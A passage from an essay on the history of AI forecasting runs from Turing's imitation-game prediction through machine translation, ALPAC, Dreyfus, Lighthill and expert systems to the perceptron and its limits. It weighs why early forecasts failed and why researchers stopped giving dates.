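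Older machines were built for narrow purposes, but a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, provided someone writes the program. Giving it a new purpose therefore takes a new program rather than a rebuilt machine.

Almost every machine people had seen had very little memory and did one job, but they drew conclusions about machines with a large memory and no fixed job. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought human works and customs were poor material for induction unless the observer had looked at a very large part of space and time. He added that people made the inference mostly without noticing, as a burnt child does when it avoids fire.

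Bayes' rule also implies that the limits of machines built before 1940 are almost no evidence against the possibility of thinking machines. If thinking machines are possible but need a store of a hundred million digits, those early machines would have been just as limited as if thinking machines were impossible. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, however many such early machines a person has seen.

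This holds only if storage was what machines lacked, and Turing was not sure that it was. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, prints a letter that Turing wrote in about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, another computer pioneer. He told her that a machine might need more storage than people would ever have, or that people might have enough storage but never find the right program.

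### Did Jefferson judge by poor machines?

Turing's most prominent opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester University, where Turing also worked. In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

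Jefferson ruled out in advance that a much better machine would satisfy him, which suggests he was not judging by the poor machines of his day. A good sonnet would not be enough without the feeling behind it, and he dismissed the mere signalling of feeling as "an easy contrivance". He took a similar view of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, and worried about demonstrations that impressed people too much. In passages that Gonçalves quotes, Jefferson grants that such a toy could seem very lifelike and that a good demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was a tortoise, but says that another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

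Jefferson also argued from physiology that sex hormones influence how animals behave, while machines have none, and that the nerve impulse is chemical as well as electrical. His argument from language was Descartes's point that a parrot repeats what it has been taught and never uses words to express thoughts of its own. All of these arguments would still have applied to a computer ten times as reliable as the one at Manchester.

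In a postscript of 1960, quoted in an online medical bibliography's entry for *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He thought people had claimed a closer likeness between the new computers and the brain than was justifiable. He was reacting to exaggeration rather than to a broken promise, since no deadline had passed. He attacked Walter's machines again in 1953 and 1956, and the postscript gives no sign that a decade of better computers had changed his mind. Such stubbornness would suggest anchoring in an expert who relied on performance, but we should expect it from Jefferson because his argument did not rely on performance.

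Turing answered Jefferson mainly under a separate heading, "The Argument from Consciousness". If inner feeling is the only proof of thought, Turing argued, nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and most people would rather accept the imitation game than accept that conclusion. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defended its choice of words in a sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would still call its answers an easy contrivance.

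Gonçalves thinks that Turing also had Jefferson in mind when he wrote about the claim that machines could never fall in love, and that Turing treated this claim as a faulty induction. Jefferson's flat statement that no mechanism could feel may have rested on an unconscious induction, but nothing in the quoted passages shows one, and they contain other reasons that Jefferson plainly held.

### Testing Turing's diagnosis

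Turing's argument shows that the limits of old machines are a weak reason for denying that later ones could think. It gives no reason to believe that later ones will think, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His best one, from 1948, was that engineers could already imitate any small part of a man, as a microphone imitates the ear. But inferring from this that they could imitate a whole man is also an induction, based on a sample hardly better than the one he criticised.

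Turing had no data on why people disbelieved, only two observations from experience, which suggest different causes. A few years earlier, he wrote, people were often incredulous when told what digital computers could do but not how they worked. If explaining the construction removed the doubt, it probably did come from familiarity with simpler machines. But he also noticed that people were little impressed when someone described how a machine might do one of the things they said it never could. They thought the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base". Someone who had merely generalised from too few machines should have found the new method informative. Turing concluded that such criticisms were often the argument from consciousness in disguise.

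Induction may therefore explain why people doubted what computers could do, but much less about why they refused to call it thinking. Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had discussed the subject with Turing and Jefferson in 1949, offered another explanation for the refusal in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He argued that people use "machine" to mean something without intelligence or consciousness, so "machines can think" sounds wrong whatever the machine does. One definition in a dictionary of the time supported him by contrasting machines with beings that have life, consciousness and will. On this view, people could conclude that machines can't think without looking at any. Turing could have replied that the word got its meaning from centuries of limited machines, which would make the definition an old induction that people had stopped noticing. It is hard to think of evidence from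 1950 that would settle this.

Disappointing calculators also cannot explain all doubt about machine intelligence. Descartes published his argument about machines and language in 1637, five years before Pascal's adding machine. He did know clockwork and moving statues, though, and their limits could have influenced him.

Some of Turing's contemporaries avoided the mistake of judging future machines by present ones. Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer, had objected since 1946 to the phrase "electronic brain", because the machines did only what their operators instructed. In 1949 he quoted Lovelace in support, but added that her remark left open whether later equipment might think for itself, which he called a stimulating question. Turing declared himself in thorough agreement. An article in The Spectator (1951) noted that engineers had designed the existing universal machines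 for arithmetic, but denied that this was "a matter of fundamental importance".

At the Manchester discussion in October 1949, the mathematician Max Newman said that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines. According to the notes in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he thought the denial of machine minds rested on a belief that machines cannot do anything radically new, and that people would have to investigate this belief by experiment.

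### Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

That capacity was more than 5,700 times what the Manchester computer had. Turing did not expect storage or speed to cause much trouble, and said that the problem was mainly one of programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working every day for fifty years would therefore produce

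60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

digits, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. He wanted something quicker, and proposed to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it.

By 2000, computers had the storage capacity Turing had predicted. His 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a good home computer that year, and hard disks held far more. But no program could play the imitation game nearly as well as he had predicted. Judges in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest loosely based on Turing's test, had little trouble identifying the machines. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a program had fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old boy writing in a foreign language, which excused many of its mistakes.

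A much stronger result came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent, so by this measure he was right that a machine could succeed, but his date was about 25 years too early. Interrogators took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human 56 percent of the time. That model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits. This is thousands of times more than Turing allowed, though a smaller program might also have succeeded.

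Gonçalves would not score the forecast this way, because he reads the 30 percent as rhetoric, a vivid way to describe a future in which talk of thinking machines is ordinary. He also argues that nobody has run a real Turing test, because Turing wanted a machine that learned from experience and had no special preparation for the game. Instructions to adopt a persona would presumably count as preparation. But it seems fair to hold Turing to his forecast, since he gave a date, a time limit and a percentage, and said that the only really satisfactory support for his view would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

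Turing also predicted that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is harder to check because it would need an opinion poll, which Turing had called an absurd way to find out whether machines think. On a BBC programme in January 1952, he gave a longer forecast for a harder test. When Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, Turing answered that it would be at least a hundred years.

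Turing's missed date shows that someone can recognise the limits of present machines as temporary and still be badly wrong about how long they will last. It does not justify the induction he criticised, which assumes that future machines will share those limits. Turing judged the growth of storage well but misjudged the difficulty of programming, even though he had identified programming as the main problem.

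### Shannon's distinction and his warning

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, returned to the problem at a panel discussion in 1961. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts of machine intelligence for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes his remarks. Shannon said a friend had charted computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled the brain. At one end were people who saw computers as glorified slide rules, and at the other were people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. The friend had placed Shannon slightly towards the second group.

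Shannon thought that many of these disagreements arose because people failed to distinguish between computers in everyday use, computers running experimental learning programs, and computers that later generations might build. For example, two people can disagree about whether computers can recognise patterns because one means a payroll machine and the other means a machine that does not exist yet.

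John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, had described what computers did badly. During the panel, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted this as an account of present applications but called Pierce's general picture "static" because it relied on current machines and partly obsolete practices. Turing had made the same complaint without naming anyone. Pierce was not persuaded, and when Marvin Minsky, another founder, offered bets on what an existing computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. His question was reasonable, because a claim about later generations of computers can never be proved wrong if it has no date. McCarthy's objection therefore gave a reason to doubt Pierce's pessimism but did not support a forecast to replace it.

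Shannon reasoned from how the machines worked. He thought a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but the imitation might be very slow and would require an exact description of the brain, which nobody had. Computers did one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection usually caused errors. In the brain, a large fraction of the neurons seemed to be active at once, and many could fail without a complete breakdown. His doubts therefore applied to existing designs rather than to all machines. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part's role was easy to describe. He expected suitable hardware within a decade, but thought the design might be very difficult to invent.

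In 1963 Shannon gave two reasons why predictions about technology go wrong. The first is that people extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their predictions are more often than not "far too conservative". The second is that people extend existing trends, so they predict faster trains but not the aeroplane.

A straight-line forecast of exponential growth quickly falls far short. If a computer's speed doubles every two years, someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and then draws a straight line will expect 11 after twenty years, but the actual figure will be 1,024. Shannon was describing a general tendency, however, and this arithmetic applies only to things that compound. Components were improving at roughly that pace, but nobody had shown that the intelligence of programs was.

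His own predictions in the same article were cautious. He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb, but nothing very spectacular from simulated networks of neurons without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Machine translation was mediocre, and he thought the next step would be very difficult because the computer would need some primitive notion of meaning. He judged that machines would not become smarter than people and take over for a long time, if ever, because the machines of his day had such a low "I.Q. level" and because it was so hard to write programs that could handle a wide range of problems.

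Muehlhauser finds these expectations reasonable in hindsight. But the remark about I.Q. uses the evidence Turing had warned against, since machines in 1963 would have been unintelligent whether the takeover was thirty years away or three hundred. The difficulty of general programming was a better reason for caution, and Turing had underestimated it when he chose the year 2000.

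## The first AI programs and the retreat from long-range forecasts, 1954–1984

The first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954, went very well. It gave sponsors and journalists a good impression of the field, and the sponsors kept that impression for about ten years. When Shannon called machine translation mediocre in 1963, its output was harder to read than it had been in 1954.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

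On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, planned the experiment. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and the machine printed lines such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." The story was on front pages the next morning.

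Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs how the system worked. Its dictionary held 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and put the words in order by checking code numbers on neighbouring entries. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle, so a code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending of *ugla* carried the number for "angle", while *uglya*, with a different ending, came out as "coal".

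That rule used a real difference between two Russian words, but others worked only for the sentences on the cards. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code attached to the word before it. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", so the program correctly produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but it would have mistranslated a sentence describing Vladimir as an important factor in something.

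Garvin built the dictionary around just over sixty sentences, mostly about chemistry, with a dozen or so on general subjects. None was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so he mostly avoided sentences that would need "the" or "a" in English. Hutchins thinks that Garvin could have added more chemistry by putting new substances into the same patterns, but that the general sentences offered no basis for expansion.

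Dostert was fairly careful in describing what he had shown. He called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might be translating in important fields of several languages. He thought that about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used about one rule for every 42 entries, but he expected one for every 200 to be enough in a vocabulary eighty times as large, which would also bring in the ambiguities that Garvin had kept out.

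The Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million, through the National Science Foundation. The enlarged team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. Other groups started work in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, several of them prompted by the demonstration. Many specialists already in the field had disliked the demonstration, partly because Dostert had announced his research through the newspapers and partly because the system was obviously incomplete.

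### What the ALPAC committee measured

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for the three agencies that funded machine translation research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up what became the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It first met in April 1964 under John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to convert in 1961. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as producing useful target text from source text without any human translation or editing. By that definition, the report said, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect."

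The committee printed translations of the same Russian article about space biology from four then-current systems. One translated guinea pigs, which are called "sea pigs" in Russian, as "maritime piglets". Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". A third gave every possible meaning, separated by slashes, and left the reader to choose. The committee then printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system, which were far easier to read.

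The committee also had figures from a study by the American Institutes for Research, which had given readers the same Russian documents in three English versions: raw output from the US Air Force's translation system, the same output corrected by an editor, and a human translation. The table shows how much worse readers of the machine versions did than readers of the human one.

| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
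|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These results are better than the samples suggest. A physicist could get quite a lot out of the unedited text, though slowly. But the edited version had few advantages over a human translation. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for it, compared with $33 for outside translators. A government translation service, whose work reviewers thought was better, cost $16 per 1,000 English words, though the different units make that price not directly comparable. The average edited document took 109 days. Georgetown had tried editing its output in 1962, after eight years of work, and found it more expensive and slightly slower than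 ordinary translation.

The committee also found no shortage of translators. The government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, more than the government spent on translation in a year. The members asked what the machine would be worth if it worked, as Airy had with the Difference Engine, and said their attitude might have been different if the need had been pressing.

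Hutchins criticises ALPAC's members for using the 1954 sentences as a standard when Garvin had designed that system for a small set of examples. This seems a little harsh. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging", and said in a footnote that good output from selected text had no practical significance and only limited theoretical significance. The members seem to have understood that the 1954 sentences were easy. But they did not show that translation programs had become worse since then, because nobody had run the 1954 system on an article about space biology.

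The committee also had a reason for its pessimism. Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Pierce that fully automatic translation would come some day but needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had. He had written in 1964 that the field had met "a semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, MIT's first researcher on the subject, had made a similar case in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens takes the pen to be a child's playpen. No rule about neighbouring words will supply that knowledge, so Bar-Hillel could say which fixes would fail and on which sentences.

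The members wanted research on language to continue, and Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it. He asked for large projects because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". But most readers remembered the verdict on translation. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee in *Science*, counted only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose." The Air Force still used it, and switched to a newer system, Systran, in 1970. For a long time afterwards, unedited output was good enough only in narrow fields such as weather reports, so the 1966 forecast held up well.

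### Simon's predictions and their context

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had better grounds for optimism than Dostert. They had written a program called the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw and tested it on theorems that nobody had chosen to suit it. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

In a talk in 1957 Simon said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to grow "in a visible future" until it was as wide as that of the human mind. He put no date on that, but he predicted some narrower achievements within ten years. He said that by then a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of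 computer programs. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than he had predicted.

People more often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to list work in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, and doubts that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines are also able to do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. The list makes Simon's economic forecast more moderate, but it does little to weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

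Some of his colleagues were as hopeful. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design better machines in about 1978, setting off an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years. His forecast seems to have moved from 16 years away to 24, though the two events are not quite the same.

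The most extravagant forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, that the article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and that a researcher the journalist interviewed called many of the quotations imaginary.

### Combinatorial explosion

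Many of the early programs solved problems by search. They tried possible steps, then possible steps after those, until some chain of steps reached the goal. The trouble with this is that the number of chains multiplies with every step, which computer scientists call combinatorial explosion. Suppose that three steps are possible at each point, so that there are 3^n chains of n steps, and that the program checks 1,000 chains a second. To check them all, it needs

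- for 5 steps, 3^5 = 243 chains, or about a quarter of a second;
- for 20 steps, 3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion chains, or about 40 days;
- for 30 steps, 3^30 ≈ 2 × 10^14 chains, or about 6,500 years.

When each step triples the work, a computer a thousand times as fast gets only about six steps further in the same time, because 3^6 is 729.

Programmers knew this and used heuristics, rules of thumb for skipping steps that look unpromising. If a heuristic removes one choice in three, a 20-step problem shrinks to 2^20 chains, about a million, and takes some 17 minutes instead of 40 days. But a 40-step problem would still take 35 years, and the heuristic may discard the step that leads to the answer.

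Translation has the same difficulty. If each of 20 words in a sentence has two possible meanings, the sentence has about a million readings. A human translator rules out nearly all of them by knowing what the writer is talking about. In Garvin's sentences, a code on the next word was usually enough to pick the right meaning.

This arithmetic explains why success on a toy problem was poor evidence that a method would work on harder ones. A program that can solve five-step problems will solve them whether or not its method could manage thirty steps, so the likelihood ratio is close to one, as it is when a crude first machine fails. Forecasters needed to know how running time grew with problem size, and few of the demonstrations showed that.

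### Dreyfus's criticism and the game with Mac Hack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, described this pattern in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He found that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each had a striking success with simple cases, then slowed down when researchers went on to harder ones. He thought researchers were counting any success as progress towards intelligence, and that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Mistaking an early success with a simple program for the beginning of a practical intelligent machine is known as the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus later credited to Bar-Hillel.

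Dreyfus also offered an explanation for the slowdown. A good chess player first notices that some part of the board looks weak or promising and only then counts out what might happen there, rather than starting by examining hundreds of moves. Dreyfus called this marginal awareness of the whole position "fringe consciousness". He thought people rely on similar abilities when they ignore an irrelevant meaning of a word or see what matters in a problem, and that programmers could not replace these abilities with explicit rules applied to separate facts.

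Dreyfus was describing the standard of computer chess in 1965. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with Simon's date for the world championship only two years away. He did not write that a computer could never play good chess, though many readers took him to mean that, including Alvin Toffler in the bestseller *Future Shock* (1970).

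In 1967 MIT researchers arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's chess program, Mac Hack, and he lost. An artificial intelligence newsletter reported the result under a headline joking that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus was a weak player, so the game mainly showed that programs had reached amateur standard by 1967. That is compatible with his statement about 1965, but it counts somewhat against his view that progress in chess had stalled.

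Later chess results were further evidence against him. A program reached master level in 1983, and the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions. Neither needed anything like fringe consciousness. Chess has a small board, fixed rules and a clear result, so hardware and clever pruning could make search very effective.

Dreyfus's broader criticism has lasted better. Programs built on hand-written rules did not handle language and everyday common sense as well as Simon and Minsky had expected, and the programs that eventually handled language well learned from examples. Muehlhauser had heard that Dreyfus argued badly and knew little about the field, an impression some histories support. After reading the 1965 paper, he decided that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that the researchers hardly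 answered Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Dreyfus made himself easier to misrepresent by writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Muehlhauser admits that he read the paper knowing how the next fifty years had gone, and he did not explain his judgment in detail.

There is little sign that Dreyfus became sceptical because the machines were poor. He had already made sceptical comments in the discussions of 1961, and his arguments came from a school of philosophy that studies how people experience the world. He used the programs' record as evidence for a position he already held.

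### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

In Britain, Sir James Lighthill, an outsider who specialised in fluid dynamics, made the case against artificial intelligence. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had asked him for a personal view of the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists.

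Lighthill divided the work into three categories. A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. B, which was supposed to connect the other two, was building robots, by which he meant devices that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He found respectable progress in A and C, though less than people had hoped, and even greater disappointment in B. He thought much of the trouble came from combinatorial explosion. General methods took impossibly long on real problems, and programs did well only after people had put in detailed knowledge of the subject.

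According to *Lighthill report*, an encyclopaedia article, he also forecast that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. A good deal of A did become ordinary engineering. But robot research was larger in 1998 than in 1973, so he was wrong about B, the category he criticised most.

John McCarthy replied to Lighthill from Stanford in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He complained that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving itself, whether by a person or a machine. He said that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, since heuristics were meant to reduce it. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems, and that inventors of general problem-solving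 schemes had published mistaken predictions with dates. He wished that these inventors would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

McCarthy was still willing to bet on chess. Lighthill had complained that programs played only like experienced amateurs, and McCarthy answered that he would lose £250 if they were no better by 1978. He lost the bet to the Scottish master David Levy. But he refused to name a date by which a lack of master-level chess should count as a disappointment for the whole field. He thought such play would probably require a program to recognise general patterns on the board, and he was wrong about that in much the same way as Dreyfus.

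Lighthill's survey had a large effect in Britain. An introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence among academics and in the funding body that lasted almost a decade, and other histories report that the government stopped supporting the research at all but two universities. American laboratories fared better. Historians disagree about when their difficulties began, and the historian Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 a boom. The American case is therefore a rough check on whether a lack of money made the pessimists look right. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgment that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before. If that is correct, the problem was hard even for researchers with funding.

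### The survey of 1972 and the silence afterwards

Just before Lighthill's survey came out, Donald Michie of Edinburgh asked 67 British and American computer scientists when they expected computing systems with "intelligence at adult human level". All of them worked in machine intelligence or close to it. As Muehlhauser reports the answers, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

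The 27 percent were wrong. Those who chose the longest period did best, since few people would say that such a system existed even by 2022. But six years after the committee's verdict on translation and seven after Dreyfus's paper, a majority expected human-level machines within fifty years. If answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was a little over forty years. Most respondents had not given up on the idea, though nobody seems to have asked how sure they were.

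Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machine intelligence as something to expect in the medium term. Of the 65 published forecasts by individuals in the collection he used, only three date from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. In all three, the forecaster estimated the brain's computing power and extended the growth of computer power until it reached that figure. The method does not depend on how well existing programs perform, so a poor demonstration could hardly affect the result. It also leaves out the difficulty of writing the program, the problem that had made Turing's forecast fail.

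Others still discussed when machine intelligence might arrive but stopped committing themselves to a date. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years", a range that no result in his lifetime was likely to prove wrong. He said it needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he described as 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project.

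### Expert systems and the 1984 panel

Excitement returned in the early 1980s with a more modest product, the expert system. It applies rules that programmers have collected from specialists in a narrow field, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The narrow field limits combinatorial explosion because the rules eliminate most possibilities before the program considers them. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed, and by 1986 it was saving an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

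Muehlhauser thinks this enthusiasm was mainly about useful products and had little to do with human-level intelligence. Even so, it worried people who remembered the 1960s. In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* warned readers about the first-step fallacy by name. In the same article, Patrick Winston of MIT said that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was hard to get. He feared that "romantic expectations" would again end in great disappointment. Two years later Minsky and Roger Schank told the same writer that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

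The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel discussion among senior researchers on the danger of inflated expectations. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, described a "deep unease" among those who had been in the field for more than about four years, who feared that disaster would follow. He imagined companies failing, funding running out and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and he asked his colleagues to prevent this by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The worry was reasonable, since the market for specialised artificial intelligence computers collapsed in 1987.

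McDermott's remark about length of service resembles a test for anchoring, in which two experts see the same evidence but began at different times. The veterans were gloomier than the newcomers, but anchoring isn't needed to explain their caution. They had watched an earlier set of promises fail, which was evidence the newcomers lacked or at least had not lived through, and they could explain what was wrong with the new systems.

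### Why the forecasts stopped

Anchoring on poor early results explains very little of the retreat. The first results people saw in translation and theorem proving were good, and the forecasts that followed were too optimistic. When an early result did mislead a forecaster, as with Dostert's 100 rules, that result was a success. Pierce and Dreyfus had doubts in 1961, well before the disappointments that made them famous.

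Broken promises fit the record better, since pessimism was greatest in translation, where developers had promised results within five years and sponsors had spent $20 million. Chess programs also missed their deadline badly, but they kept improving, and McCarthy was still betting on them in the 1970s. Combinatorial explosion and the need for world knowledge gave researchers sound reasons to lengthen their forecasts, as Good did, but not to stop forecasting.

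The retreat from long-range forecasts probably had more to do with reputation than with changed beliefs. McDermott's opening remarks were about what high expectations would do to the field, and he did not estimate how far away intelligent machines were. Michie's survey respondents had been willing to give dates when asked. Once funding depended on applications such as expert systems, a researcher had little to gain from publishing a date for human-level intelligence and could look foolish later. This explanation is partly a guess, because Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey between Michie's and one in 2005. It is therefore impossible to tell how many researchers had changed their minds and how many had just stopped sharing their views.

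The published forecasts can't settle the question, because they are few and come from a small circle. Of the 65 in the collection, 5 come from the field's founders, 18 from a group of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for a research institute with ties to the futurists assembled the collection, often without seeing the original publications, and Muehlhauser found several forecasts they had missed. Most early papers on artificial intelligence contain no forecast, and he suspects researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one.

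## Neural networks and computer Go after weak early results, 1958–2016

While Simon, Newell and Minsky were writing programs out of explicit rules, other researchers were building neural networks, machines that learned from examples. A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. The results disappointed most experts for much of the next fifty years, until a contest in 2012 changed the field's opinion almost at once. Programs for the board game Go were also weak for decades, but in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players.

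### What the perceptron could do

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, first showed his perceptron to the public in Washington on 7 July 1958. He simulated it on a five-ton IBM 704 computer at the US Weather Bureau, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. After about fifty trials, the program could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

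Rosenblatt's group then built the machine, the Mark 1. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes how it worked. Its 400 light sensors had mostly random wiring to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections led from those to eight response units. Motors turned dials to change the strength, or weight, of each adjustable connection, and the equipment filled a room. A response unit multiplies each incoming signal v by its connection's weight w and adds up the results. It gives an output of 1 if

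w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To train the machine, a person shows it a pattern and checks the output. If a unit gave 0 when it should have given 1, the trainer slightly raises the weights on its active connections, and in the opposite case lowers them. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if any set of weights will do the task, this procedure finds one in a finite number of steps.

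For some tasks no such set exists. The simplest is exclusive-or, which requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each of the four cases puts a condition on the weights:

| v₁ | v₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

If w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ, their sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. But the last case requires the sum to be less than θ, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

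One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, and so gives the right answers. Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a review to illustrate the limits of single-layer machines and noted that machines with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a reliable rule for training the extra layers. Rosenblatt's rule does not specify which units in those layers to change when the final output is wrong.

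### What Minsky and Papert proved

The exclusive-or problem was a small example of the limits that Minsky and Papert described in *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked which properties of a figure a perceptron can detect when each association unit receives input from only part of the image. A perceptron can detect whether a figure is convex using units that each check three points, because a figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. But they proved that no perceptron whose units each receive input from only a small area can detect whether a figure is in one piece.

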